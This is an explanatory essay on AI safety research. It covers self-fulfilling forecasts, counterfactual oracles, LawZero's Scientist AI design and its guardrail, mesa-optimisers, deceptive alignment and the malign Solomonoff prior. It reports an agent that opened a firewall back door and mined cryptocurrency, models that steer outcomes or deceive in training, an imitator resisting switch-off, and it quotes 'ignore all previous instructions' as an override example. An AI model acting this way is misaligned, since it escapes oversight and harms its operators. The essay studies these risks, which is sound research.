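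Maxwell wasn't sure this would happen, since changing one part of a story to fit another can make the whole less plausible. The argument still shows that a system's ignorance of itself isn't enough if it believes in any very reliable predictor. As a remedy, he proposed asking what would happen if people ignored all such predictors, and then asking separately about particular actions. A commenter pointed out that if people would take an action mainly because the machine had told them to, asking about that action also means asking about the machine's advice.

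### Early experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether small learning systems would change their own data to make it easier to predict. In one test, a system repeatedly guessed two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. The researchers added a loophole that made one number exactly zero in the next round if the system guessed above 0.5 for the other. If the numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the average squared error by about 0.25 in that round and lowers it by 1 in the next.

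Systems trained in the ordinary way did not use the loophole. Adding population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, led many systems to use it, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The measure of accuracy was unchanged, and each system still learned only from its current error. But guessing high made later predictions easier, so systems that happened to do it were more likely to be copied.

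They also simulated a news service that learned to predict which articles people would click. Reading about a topic made the simulated users more interested in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the system became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate systems couldn't find ways to benefit from changing users' interests.

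Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the systems between copies of the environment, so that a system that made its surroundings more predictable left the benefit to another system. This nearly always worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. The systems were tiny and the researchers had built in opportunities for influence, so the experiments can't show how often large models behave this way. But they show that a training method that seems safe can stop being safe when developers add a stage that compares finished systems. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about automated searches for better training settings, which will favor systems that steer if they score each setting by its total loss.

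### Learning only from unread answers

One remedy is to train the system only on answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed such a *counterfactual oracle* in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They made the pessimistic assumptions that it is arbitrarily intelligent, acts to get reward, and can give an answer that would persuade people to release it.

Before anyone sees an answer, a random event decides what happens to it. With a small probability, say 1 in 100, the answer is "erased". It goes to an automatic system, which waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper score. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is:

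R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and S is the score. The oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from a manipulative message. Its best strategy is always to state what it expects to happen if the answer stays secret. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive to manipulate disappears because the state of the actual world no longer affects the reward.

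Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned its normal profit. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast. With training, the error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not. For a company with a normal profit of 6, the trained network predicts 6, but once investors read the forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

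How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone planning around the company's actual earnings needs 10.5, while someone judging its health without the publicity needs 6. For warnings, the counterfactual answer is usually more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A government that asks how many infections there would be if nobody heard the forecast learns how large an outbreak it needs to prevent.

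The design has other drawbacks. If 1 answer in 100 is unread, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. It can answer only questions that an automatic system can later score, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. If an answer is erased, the operators also can't put the question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a version in which the erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to go unread. But the answers then depend on how well the system can predict a world it never observes.

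### LawZero's rule for released answers

Bengio and colleagues take a different approach in the Scientist AI, whose Predictor estimates the effects of its own answers but never learns from them during the same training run. They treat the release of an answer as an *intervention*, an action that changes the world from outside, rather than a fact that the Predictor observes. In the bank example, reading that a newspaper has forecast a 99% chance of a run is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. Making the newspaper print 99% is not evidence about the bank's past, though it may cause a run. When the Predictor considers a release, it should therefore change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones.

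The rule for an answer q to a question about y, given background information x, is:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Q is the Predictor's probability, and "do" marks the intervention. The equation requires the answer, q, to equal the Predictor's estimate after allowing for the effect of releasing q, so q must be a fixed point. The Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, searches for such an answer. On the bank's curve it would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and would choose among them by explicit criteria that people can inspect, such as the least predicted harm. It would announce 10%, whereas with a blocked signal alone the result would depend on the starting guess.

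If no answer satisfies the rule, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest or withhold its answer. In the Covid example, the closest answer is 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points, so the government would do better to ask a conditional question.

The main drawback is that somebody still has to decide which future the answer should bring about. Choosing 10% over 90% saves the bank, which few people would object to, but a forecast of an election or a war may also have several fixed points, and people will disagree about which is best. Bengio and colleagues keep this choice in the system but move it from a neural network that is hard to inspect into code that people can read and argue about.

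The rule also requires the Predictor to estimate how people will react to its own answers, which takes knowledge that a self-unaware oracle would lack. Training data contain little evidence about how the world responds to a new and unusually trusted forecaster. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Finding fixed points may also be hard. The Scaffold could check the few values that matter for a single probability, but an answer made up of many linked probabilities has too many combinations to try one by one.

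The learning signal is blocked only within a single training run. The Predictor's published answers and their consequences may enter a later version's training data as ordinary records, which is reasonable, since a forecaster should learn how banks and depositors behave. The design forbids developers to choose between versions based on how accurate their published forecasts were. This rule is hard for a business to keep, because customers will prefer the forecaster with the best record. A developer who kept the version with the best record would be doing by hand what population-based training did in the experiments.

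## How the Scientist AI design keeps goals out of training

Apart from the rule for released answers, LawZero designed the rest of its Scientist AI, from the training data to the code that releases answers, so that nothing in training would give the system a reason to prefer one outcome to another.

### Affordances, goals and intelligence

LawZero holds that a system's agency rests on its affordances (the actions open to it), its goal-directedness and its intelligence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call these three pillars and argue that removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. LawZero therefore wants to build up intelligence, meaning the ability to learn, remember and reason efficiently, while limiting the other two. Affordances are easier to limit than goal-directedness because engineers can list the actions they have made available, but nobody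 can read a list of preferences off a neural network.

Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, is not goal-directed if it learns how often each category occurs, but it becomes goal-directed if its developers make errors on one category count double in training. Suppose 10% of scans of a certain kind show a tumour. A classifier trained with the ordinary log loss should report a 10% chance of a tumour. If errors on scans with tumours count twice, the report that minimises the loss is (2 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 18%.

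The developers may have a good reason for the doubling, since missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. But the resulting 18% is no longer the chance of a tumour, because it combines a probability with a preference, which are separate in decision theory. LawZero wants the system to report 10% and let people decide how cautious to be.

### Where unplanned goals come from

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency from implicit agency. Agency is explicit when developers wrap a model in a program that prompts it to keep working until it finishes the task, because anyone can read the program. It is implicit when drives form inside the network without anyone putting them there. As an example, LawZero cites a December 2025 preprint by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. They reported that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside address,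 in effect opening a back door in the company's firewall, and had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

The incident does not show where the unwanted behaviour came from. LawZero acknowledges that most studies of such cases identify signs of implicit agency without tracing its source. It proposes that a model first learns to imitate human writing, including writing by people who state and pursue goals, and that developers then reward the model for good results, which teaches it to pursue goals more coherently.

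The Scientist AI design has a measure for each stage of training where goals could arise. Contextualization, which rewrites the training data, is meant to stop the system from learning to imitate people. Consequence invariance, a restriction on training, is meant to stop it from learning to seek results.

### Recording claims as claims

A language model learns to predict the words of a sentence whether or not the sentence is true. Bengio and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. An ordinary model would train on that sentence as it stands. Bengio and colleagues would first put "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" in front of the claim, so that the resulting sentence is true even though the claim is false.

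Every record in the rewritten data is either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven mathematical result. A communication act reports that somebody said or wrote something, with the source, the place of publication and the date. Text counts as a communication act unless there is a specific reason to treat it as fact, so even published scientific theories normally enter the data as claims. The format can also hold sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said hello, and "Red is the best color" becomes a record of somebody's taste.

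The same step should keep the system from adopting human motives. If a character in a novel says that nobody will ever switch her off, the data record that an author wrote this line in a novel. The system has to explain why the line exists, and it is not rewarded for writing a similar one. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero also expects some protection against hostile users, though it says this needs more study. The words "ignore all previous instructions" would reach the system as the fact that somebody wrote them, so it would have no reason to obey.

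Fornasiere and colleagues consider what would happen if people flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would learn to repeat it. They argue that with contextualized data, each copy would mainly teach the system more about the people who post it.

If members of a flat-Earth group would be equally likely to post that the Earth is flat whatever its shape, their posts are not evidence either way, however many there are. But if the system judged each post to be just 1% more likely if the Earth were flat, and treated the posts as independent, a thousand posts would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Labelling claims as claims is therefore not enough. The system also has to learn that many copies of a claim often have a single origin, which the names and dates in the records should help it do.

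Contextualization does not remove the system's knowledge of how people behave. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system could still do everything a text predictor does, because someone could ask how likely a given word is to come next in a passage. A user might therefore ask what an expert chemist would do next to make an illegal drug, and the answer would be as useful as the chemist's advice. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only questions about facts and refuse questions about what agents would do.

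### Estimating what is true

The Predictor is a neural network that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, it receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. Language models instead calculate the probability of the next word. If such a model gives "flat" a high probability after "the Earth is", it has learned that people often write "the Earth is flat".

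The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after taking all the data into account. The reasoner starts with a *prior*, which gives some weight to every causal model, meaning an account of what causes what that someone could write as a program. Shorter programs get more weight. The reasoner then increases the weight of models that made the data likely and reduces the weight of the others. In symbols, the probability of a statement y in a context x is:

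P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is the prior, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_n is the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data alone determine each number, regardless of who will read it. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is badly chosen.

Computing the posterior also doesn't require a desire to learn more. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. If an event has a 90% chance under one theory and a 20% chance under the other, and the theories have equal weight, the answer is 55%. A knowledge-seeking agent would want to run an experiment to find out which theory is right. The Scientist AI would report 55% without seeking more evidence.

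The posterior covers too many causal models to calculate exactly, so training can't compare the Predictor's answers with the right ones. Bengio and colleagues instead require a training objective that equals zero at the posterior and is higher for any other set of answers, and they want training to move the Predictor towards the posterior by removing inconsistencies. Suppose the Predictor gives a 30% chance that a river will flood, and a 50% chance that a certain road will close if it does. It must then give a 15% chance to both happening. If it gives 25%, the objective can penalise the mismatch without anyone knowing whether the river will flood.

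Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that when an objective has only one best solution, more computing power should bring a system closer to that solution, making it both more accurate and safer. They contrasted this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. But their argument is about the solution that training approaches, and a real system will always stop short of it.

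Training starts from a network with random settings. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that such a network has no goals, since pursuing one in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices that would hardly ever arise by chance. The posterior that training aims to reach has no goals either, so they see the danger as lying in the stages between. The 2026 paper rules out starting from an existing language model, which would have learned from raw text before seeing any contextualized records.

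### Proposing hidden facts

Most of what people want to know never appears in the data as a factual observation. For example, historians have letters and chronicles but no measurement of why a king went to war. The Explainer proposes hidden facts that might account for the records. When a record reports that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. Training then adjusts the Predictor according to how well its estimates for these proposals account for the records.

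Suppose that a spa claims on its website that the local spring water lowers blood pressure. The Explainer proposes that the water works, and also that the spa would make the claim anyway to attract visitors. The Predictor starts with a 10% chance that the water works, a 95% chance that the spa would make the claim if it does, and an 80% chance that the spa would make the claim if it doesn't. The claim raises the chance that the water works only slightly, to (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12%. If the data also include a trial that found no effect, a result with a 10% chance if the water works and a 90% chance if it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 1.4%.

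Fornasiere and colleagues think the Explainer does not need to be as neutral as the Predictor. Computer scientists have long studied systems in which a powerful but untrustworthy "prover" supplies arguments and a limited but reliable "verifier" checks them. Similarly, a misleading proposal from the Explainer should do no harm if the Predictor gives it a low probability. The system can also return the list of proposals with its answer, so people can inspect them.

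However, an explainer can mislead by leaving something out. If it omitted the spa's profit from the claim, the Predictor might put the chance of a false claim at 20% instead of 80%, and its estimated probability that the water works would rise from 12% to about 35%, even though every proposal it scored was reasonable. The Predictor might have learned of the profit motive elsewhere and allow for it unprompted, but the Explainer exists because the Predictor can't consider everything.

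A deeper worry is that in fields where the data contain almost nothing but claims, "x is true" might lose its ordinary meaning and come to mean "people generally say x". Bengio and colleagues answer that real facts make better explanations because one fact can account for many records. A single earthquake explains newspaper reports in ten countries, seismograph readings and insurance claims, whereas a model without the earthquake needs a separate reason for each. A statement must also fit with its translations, its consequences and whatever contradicts it, which should bring its meaning closer to the ordinary one.

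This works well for earthquakes, which leave physical traces, but popular myths are harder. The hidden fact that millions of people believe a claim can explain thousands of books and websites as simply as the claim being true would, and only measurements can distinguish the two explanations. Bengio and colleagues describe their answer as an unproven premise that needs testing. They propose checking whether a trained system gives matching answers when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it keeps questions about a fact separate from questions about what people say.

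### Checking an answer before release

Besides choosing among answers that would make themselves true, the Scaffold runs a check called the Guardrail. LawZero illustrates the check with a user who asks whether a list of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. Before the user sees this number, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a harmful event is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the Scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

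The Guardrail measures the added risk in *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The Scaffold withholds an answer when

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers set. In LawZero's example the chance of harm after release is 30%. If the chance without release is 1%, the difference is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, and any threshold below that would block the answer.

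Because the check uses log-odds, it is very sensitive to proportional increases in small risks. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 scores 0.69, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% scores 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds ten thousand times as much risk. This suits designers who want to catch rare disasters early, but they would probably also want to limit the absolute increase.

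The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but if somebody asks which antidote to give a poisoned child, not answering could be the worst response. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

The Guardrail decides whether to release or withhold an answer based on the consequences. The Predictor must not choose this way, but the Guardrail's decision rule, like the one for choosing among fixed points, is in code that people can read. The Guardrail uses the Predictor's estimates, so if the Predictor learned to underestimate harm, even a perfectly written Guardrail would let dangerous answers through.

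### Training without a stake in the outcome

The Guardrail uses the Predictor to forecast the effects of the Predictor's own answers, so the design has to let the Predictor model these effects without giving it a preference among them. Rewarding accuracy can create a preference for outcomes that make its predictions come true, as in the bank example. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that his team will lose in the World Cup and then plays badly.

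LawZero's remedy is *consequence invariance*, which means that no training signal may depend on the effects of the predictor's released answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This requirement applies to the objective, the rule for adjusting the network, and the choice among saved versions of it. It rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on results in the world and training a system for its expected future performance.

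The ban still allows developers to train the Predictor to forecast consequences, which the rule for released answers requires. The footballer would have to estimate Brazil's chances both if he forecast a defeat and if he forecast a victory, without gaining anything by choosing between the forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making such hypothetical estimates accurate is an open problem, because only one answer to each question is released.

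Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build the ban into the training objective. The first part of the objective would teach the Predictor to explain past records. The second would teach it to apply the same explanations to the future, with the learning signal blocked so that errors about the future could not alter the explanations. This works only if the same causes operate in the past and the future, as the laws of physics do. The approach makes less sense for a new institution or technology, which may have no close counterpart in the data.

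### Reshuffling equally likely futures

A ban on certain signals governs how developers write their code, but Bengio and colleagues also wanted a mathematical property that captures the absence of preferences. They start from the idea that a system with no stake in the future should be indifferent to swapping two equally likely futures.

Suppose a lottery machine will draw either a red or a blue ball tomorrow, with equal chances. Every possible world in which the ball is red can be paired with one in which it is blue, and the two can be swapped. A predictor that gives red a 50% chance gives the same answer after the swap. One that gives red 60% would give blue 60% after the swap, which reveals a bias towards red that the evidence does not support.

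A permitted shuffle, written σ, has to leave the past unchanged and preserve every prior probability. It couldn't swap a rainy day that has a 5% chance with a dry one that has 95%. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted shuffle, every statement y and every context x:

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

The posterior has this property because it equals the prior probability of y, x and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data. A permitted shuffle changes neither probability, since it preserves prior probabilities and does not alter the data, which lie in the past. A predictor that answers 50% to every question also has the property, so passing the test does not show that a predictor is accurate.

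A half-trained network would almost always fail the test because its mistakes would be uneven, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process instead. If training is as likely to turn network A into network B as it is to turn the shuffled version of A into the shuffled version of B, it does not favour one equally likely future over another. A developer who gave a bonus every time the lottery ball came up red would break this rule, because the bonus would reward a network whose answers made red more likely but not its shuffled version, whose answers made blue more likely.

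### A walker who follows the forecast

The 2026 paper works through a small example in which forecasts control events. A walker on a numbered line moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor announces the chance that the next step will be to the right. If the announced chance is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real chance. If it is lower or higher than that, the real chance is 25% or 75%, whichever is nearer.

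Any announcement within the range comes true, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. A Predictor that wanted the walker at position 3 could announce 75% when the walker was left of 3, 25% when it was right of 3, and 50% when it was at 3. Starting from 0, the walker would on average move half a step right per turn and reach 3 after six turns. Every forecast would be correct, so an examiner who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

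Consequence invariance rules out this behaviour through a shuffle that swaps right and left, so that position 3 changes places with position −3. The shuffle also reverses the random events and the announcements to match. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior treats all announcements alike, so the shuffle preserves every probability and is permitted. An invariant Predictor must then announce chances at z and −z that add up to 100%, which means 50% at 0.

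| Positions | Chances of a step right when steering towards 3 | Chances of a step right when steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 75% + 75% = 150% | 50% + 50% = 100% |
| −1 and 1 | 75% + 75% = 150% | 75% + 25% = 100% |
| −3 and 3 | 75% + 50% = 125% | 75% + 25% = 100% |
| −5 and 5 | 75% + 25% = 100% | 75% + 25% = 100% |

Steering towards 3 breaks the rule at most of these positions, so no invariant Predictor can do it. Steering towards 0 satisfies the rule at every position, because the mirror leaves 0 where it is. If 0 were the edge of a cliff, consequence invariance would not stop the Predictor from leading the walker over it.

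Bengio and colleagues note that 0 is an exception, but the mirror rule also allows less obvious targets. A Predictor could push the walker outwards from 0 until it was three steps away on either side, then hold it there. The announcements at mirrored positions would still add up to 100%. Such a Predictor would steer strongly towards a certain distance from 0 without favouring 3 over −3.

More symmetries give more protection. In a variation on the example, the positions form a circle and a random event decides where the walker starts. Every rotation of the circle is then a permitted shuffle, so an invariant Predictor can't favour any one position.

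In the real world, a future in which people can still switch off an AI system is not symmetric with one in which they can't, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally likely. Bengio and colleagues note that many permitted shuffles always exist, because the random events behind any future can be swapped. A shuffle helps only if people can describe the events it swaps in questions to the Predictor, and the paper does not analyse how often they can. Its probabilistic argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident relies less on shuffles than on the absence of any signal that rewards danger.

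They also have not shown that a developer who obeys the ban on training signals always satisfies the mathematical property, though they argue that a reward for bringing about preferred outcomes would violate both. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that a system meets either condition, because its answers reveal little about how its developers trained it.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not published a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it likewise specifies the training objective by the properties it must have. The accompanying LawZero statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), points to experiments that could test its assumptions and lists agentic versions of the system as a current line of research.

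Contextualization may be the hardest part to build, because nobody can sort the internet by hand. An automatic sorter would have to recognise quotation and irony and distinguish a measurement from a claim about one. LawZero's example of a factual statement is that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. But almost anyone who knows this learned it from a published report, which looks like a communication act. The sorter would probably need to be an AI model, quite possibly one trained on raw text, so its misjudgements would reach the Predictor labelled as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect some errors of this kind, propose extra checks on the data, and warn that attackers could target the sorter.

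On 25 November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a Scientist AI prototype. The page's only experimental paper examined existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models processed a particular sentence, and every model could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The team discusses whether a model could use such disturbances, which some training methods involve, to tell that it is being trained. This question matters for safety, but the experiments do not test the Scientist AI design.

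Money is now less of an obstacle. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would estimate the risk of harm from other AI systems' actions and block those whose risk is above a threshold.

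The quickest way to build a prototype, adapting an existing language model, would not fully test the design. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, a report on LawZero's launch in 2025, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the largest scale. He said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The 2026 paper still allows experiments that adapt an existing model with contextualized data, as evidence of whether the approach improves safety and accuracy. Such a prototype could show that the data produce better-calibrated answers, but not that a system trained this way from the start never acquires goals, because the original model might already have them.

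## Whether goals can arise in a system trained only to predict

LawZero's design removes any training signal that would favour a Predictor for steering the world, but a goal could form without that signal. A network might copy goals from the people whose writing it learned to predict, or it might develop a search process with its own objective. Even a predictor with no goals could output an agent's plans, because its best explanation of the data might include an agent, or because somebody might ask a question whose most likely answer is what a hostile AI would write.

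### Human drives learned from human text

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained on human writing will absorb people's goals, including staying alive and gaining power, as well as their language. The text it is continuing determines whose goals it displays, and a long prompt can lead it to imitate a very specific type of person, who may not be kind. The system may also have far more reach than that person, since software can act on the internet quickly and in many places at once.

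Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system trained to imitate people would still be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of any human being, and training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a person's.

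Michael Cohen also co-wrote LawZero's 2026 paper, which warns about imitated drives. The two positions are compatible, because a system can do a great deal of harm without causing extinction. An accurate imitation of a fraudster commits fraud, and an accurate imitation of somebody afraid of dying might resist being switched off. The argument is also weaker for situations that no human has faced. Nobody has ever held total control, so an imitator in that position would have to extrapolate what a person would do.

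Cohen and Hutter also answer the researcher David Krueger, who suggested that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X as a person would". For example, most adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, so both descriptions fit their games. A predictor that adopted the simpler one elsewhere might look for the best way to achieve X, which could mean seizing resources that no person would seize. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that a model that predicts ordinary people in most situations and perfect planners in a few is more complicated than one that predicts people throughout. This seems right for a predictor that has learned from a wide range of human activity, most of which is far from perfect.

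In another scenario, from the writer Gwern Branwen, an imitator predicts that its own recent outputs belong to a story about a superintelligence and continues the story to the usual catastrophic end. Cohen and Hutter point out that the imitated author doesn't know how to conquer the real world, so the story would describe the conquest without a working plan. However, a human author can easily write a convincing blackmail letter, and if the imitator writes one and its output goes to a real email account, a real person will receive it.

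These arguments are about imitation alone, but today's leading models also learn by reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe them as reinforcement learners with a penalty for departing too far from a purely predictive model, and find that this safeguard can fail. Because of this reward training, the deceptive behaviour that researchers have recorded in such models can't show whether prediction alone would have produced deception.

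LawZero's answer is contextualization, which should teach the Predictor that people want to survive without teaching it to write as if it did.

### A search process inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highest on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

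Training is an optimiser in this sense. The network it produces may follow rules of thumb, or it may itself search. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that searches a "mesa-optimiser", and its objective is whichever one happened to work during training. They compare it to the human brain. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people plan for other ends and may decide not to have children.

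Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be perfect either way. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and a red chair. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which the learned optimiser understands the training objective and does well on it only as a means to some other end. They describe the conditions that produce learned optimisers as "very poorly understood".

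Their examples of learned goals come from systems trained by reward, and it is less obvious what a learned optimiser would do inside a predictor. Predicting a chess master's next move might well involve searching for good moves. Yudkowsky has argued that any system able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it is dangerous by itself. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what they do. To predict how a manager will buy computers, the routine might plan with actions such as sending an email or making a payment. It outputs a list of actions that would work if somebody took them, but it does not send the email itself.

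Computing a plan would be enough to carry it out only if the plan's actions were writing particular values into the computer's own memory. Planning with such actions would not help a network predict people.

Cohen and Hutter also reply to Yudkowsky's older argument that a good thinker needs goals to choose its thoughts. They suppose that part of a network chooses what to compute next in order to predict accurately. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do. A simple model covers only their effects on the rest of the calculation, until the answer comes out. A more complicated one adds that the calculation runs on a computer on Earth, where an odd pattern of activity might affect things outside the machine. Both models fit everything the network has experienced, because engineers build computers so that calculations don't disturb their surroundings. Cohen and Hutter therefore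 expect training to produce the simple model, which gives the network no reason to look for outside effects.

The argument depends on how much extra information the complicated model needs. A predictor that has read widely already knows about computers and about ways to make them leak signals. Cohen and Hutter reply that this knowledge covers the choices the system actually makes, while a planner also has to know what would follow from choices it considers and rejects. This requires additional rules connecting its options to a particular machine. In the dispute about the Predict-O-Matic, evhub thought a similar connection would need very little extra information. Nobody has measured how much a real network would need.

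Deceptive alignment would require even more of a predictor. The network would have to contain an agent that knows it is in training, predicts accurately so that training does not change it, and pursues its own goals once people start using the system. The first of Cohen and Hutter's two objections is that such an agent would exist only because it helps with prediction, and prediction requires no beliefs about what happens after the next adjustment to the network, or about which object in the world the agent is.

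The second is that the agent could not protect itself. Some other part of the network would be doing the prediction, and the agent's only contribution during training would be to let it proceed, which takes no ability. Training would tend to replace the agent with something that always lets the prediction proceed, or reuse its parameters to improve the predictions. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that can name the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network will gradually lose its ability to recognise artists.

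They don't regard this argument as conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built. It also relies on competition for the network's settings. Training removes what makes predictions worse and reuses what could make them better, but a very large network may have room for a component that neither worsens predictions nor could improve them. A component that acted only in a situation absent from the training data would not affect the training score.

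In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are also fairly hopeful about prediction. They write that a capable language model might internally be, among other things, a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world or a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They think prediction is the easiest objective to get a network to adopt, because it is simple, and that training on text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent. They look to tools that examine a network's internal workings to rule out that remaining possibility.

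### Explanations that contain agents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that even an ideal predictor might end up serving somebody's goals. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight. A program that simulates an entire universe can be short, because simple laws can have complicated results. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that some of these universes would produce intelligent beings with preferences, who would come to control more and more of their universes.

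Christiano restated the argument as a story in 2021, in the discussion of Cohen's post *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. After billions of years, a civilisation discovers that its physics is suspiciously simple when written as a computer program. It wonders whether it exists only as a hypothesis in somebody else's predictor, and uses a tiny part of its resources to influence that predictor. It works out what data the predictor's users are likely to care about and arranges matter in its own universe to produce the same data. The hypothesis containing the civilisation then fits the users' records perfectly. At an important moment the civilisation produces different data, which leads the users to build a machine that serves the civilisation's interests.

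Whether the predictor would follow this hypothesis depends on the length of its program, because each extra bit halves a program's weight. A program that models the data directly has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe to find the data, such as the output of one particular camera. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits. If the program containing the civilisation took 990 bits, it would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight, and the predictor would rely on it almost entirely. If it took 1,010 bits, it would have about 0.1% of the total weight.

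Christiano thinks the civilisation has the advantage because it can make its signals easy to find, by writing them in star-sized clumps of matter or building a quadrillion cameras, whereas a camera that nobody designed to be easy to find is hard to locate. The attempt would also take few resources, and even if the civilisation had only a 1% chance of trying, the hypothesis would lose only about 7 bits.

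Cohen objected that the civilisation can't know which features of its universe the program reads out. In his example, the output depends on 80 instructions, each with three equally likely settings. That makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, about 1.5 × 10³⁸, and no amount of intelligence would let the civilisation do better than guess. Christiano replied that the civilisation could ignore the many settings it can't influence and cover a large number of the others at once.

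By 2025 Cohen and Hutter had a simpler objection. The civilisation needs some method for choosing which world's data to copy, and a program that used that method directly, without the civilisation, would be shorter and fit the data just as well. They add that if the version with the civilisation were the best explanation of a predictor's data, we should also believe that hidden beings are producing people's experiences. Their objection seems the better argument, because it holds however clever the civilisation is.

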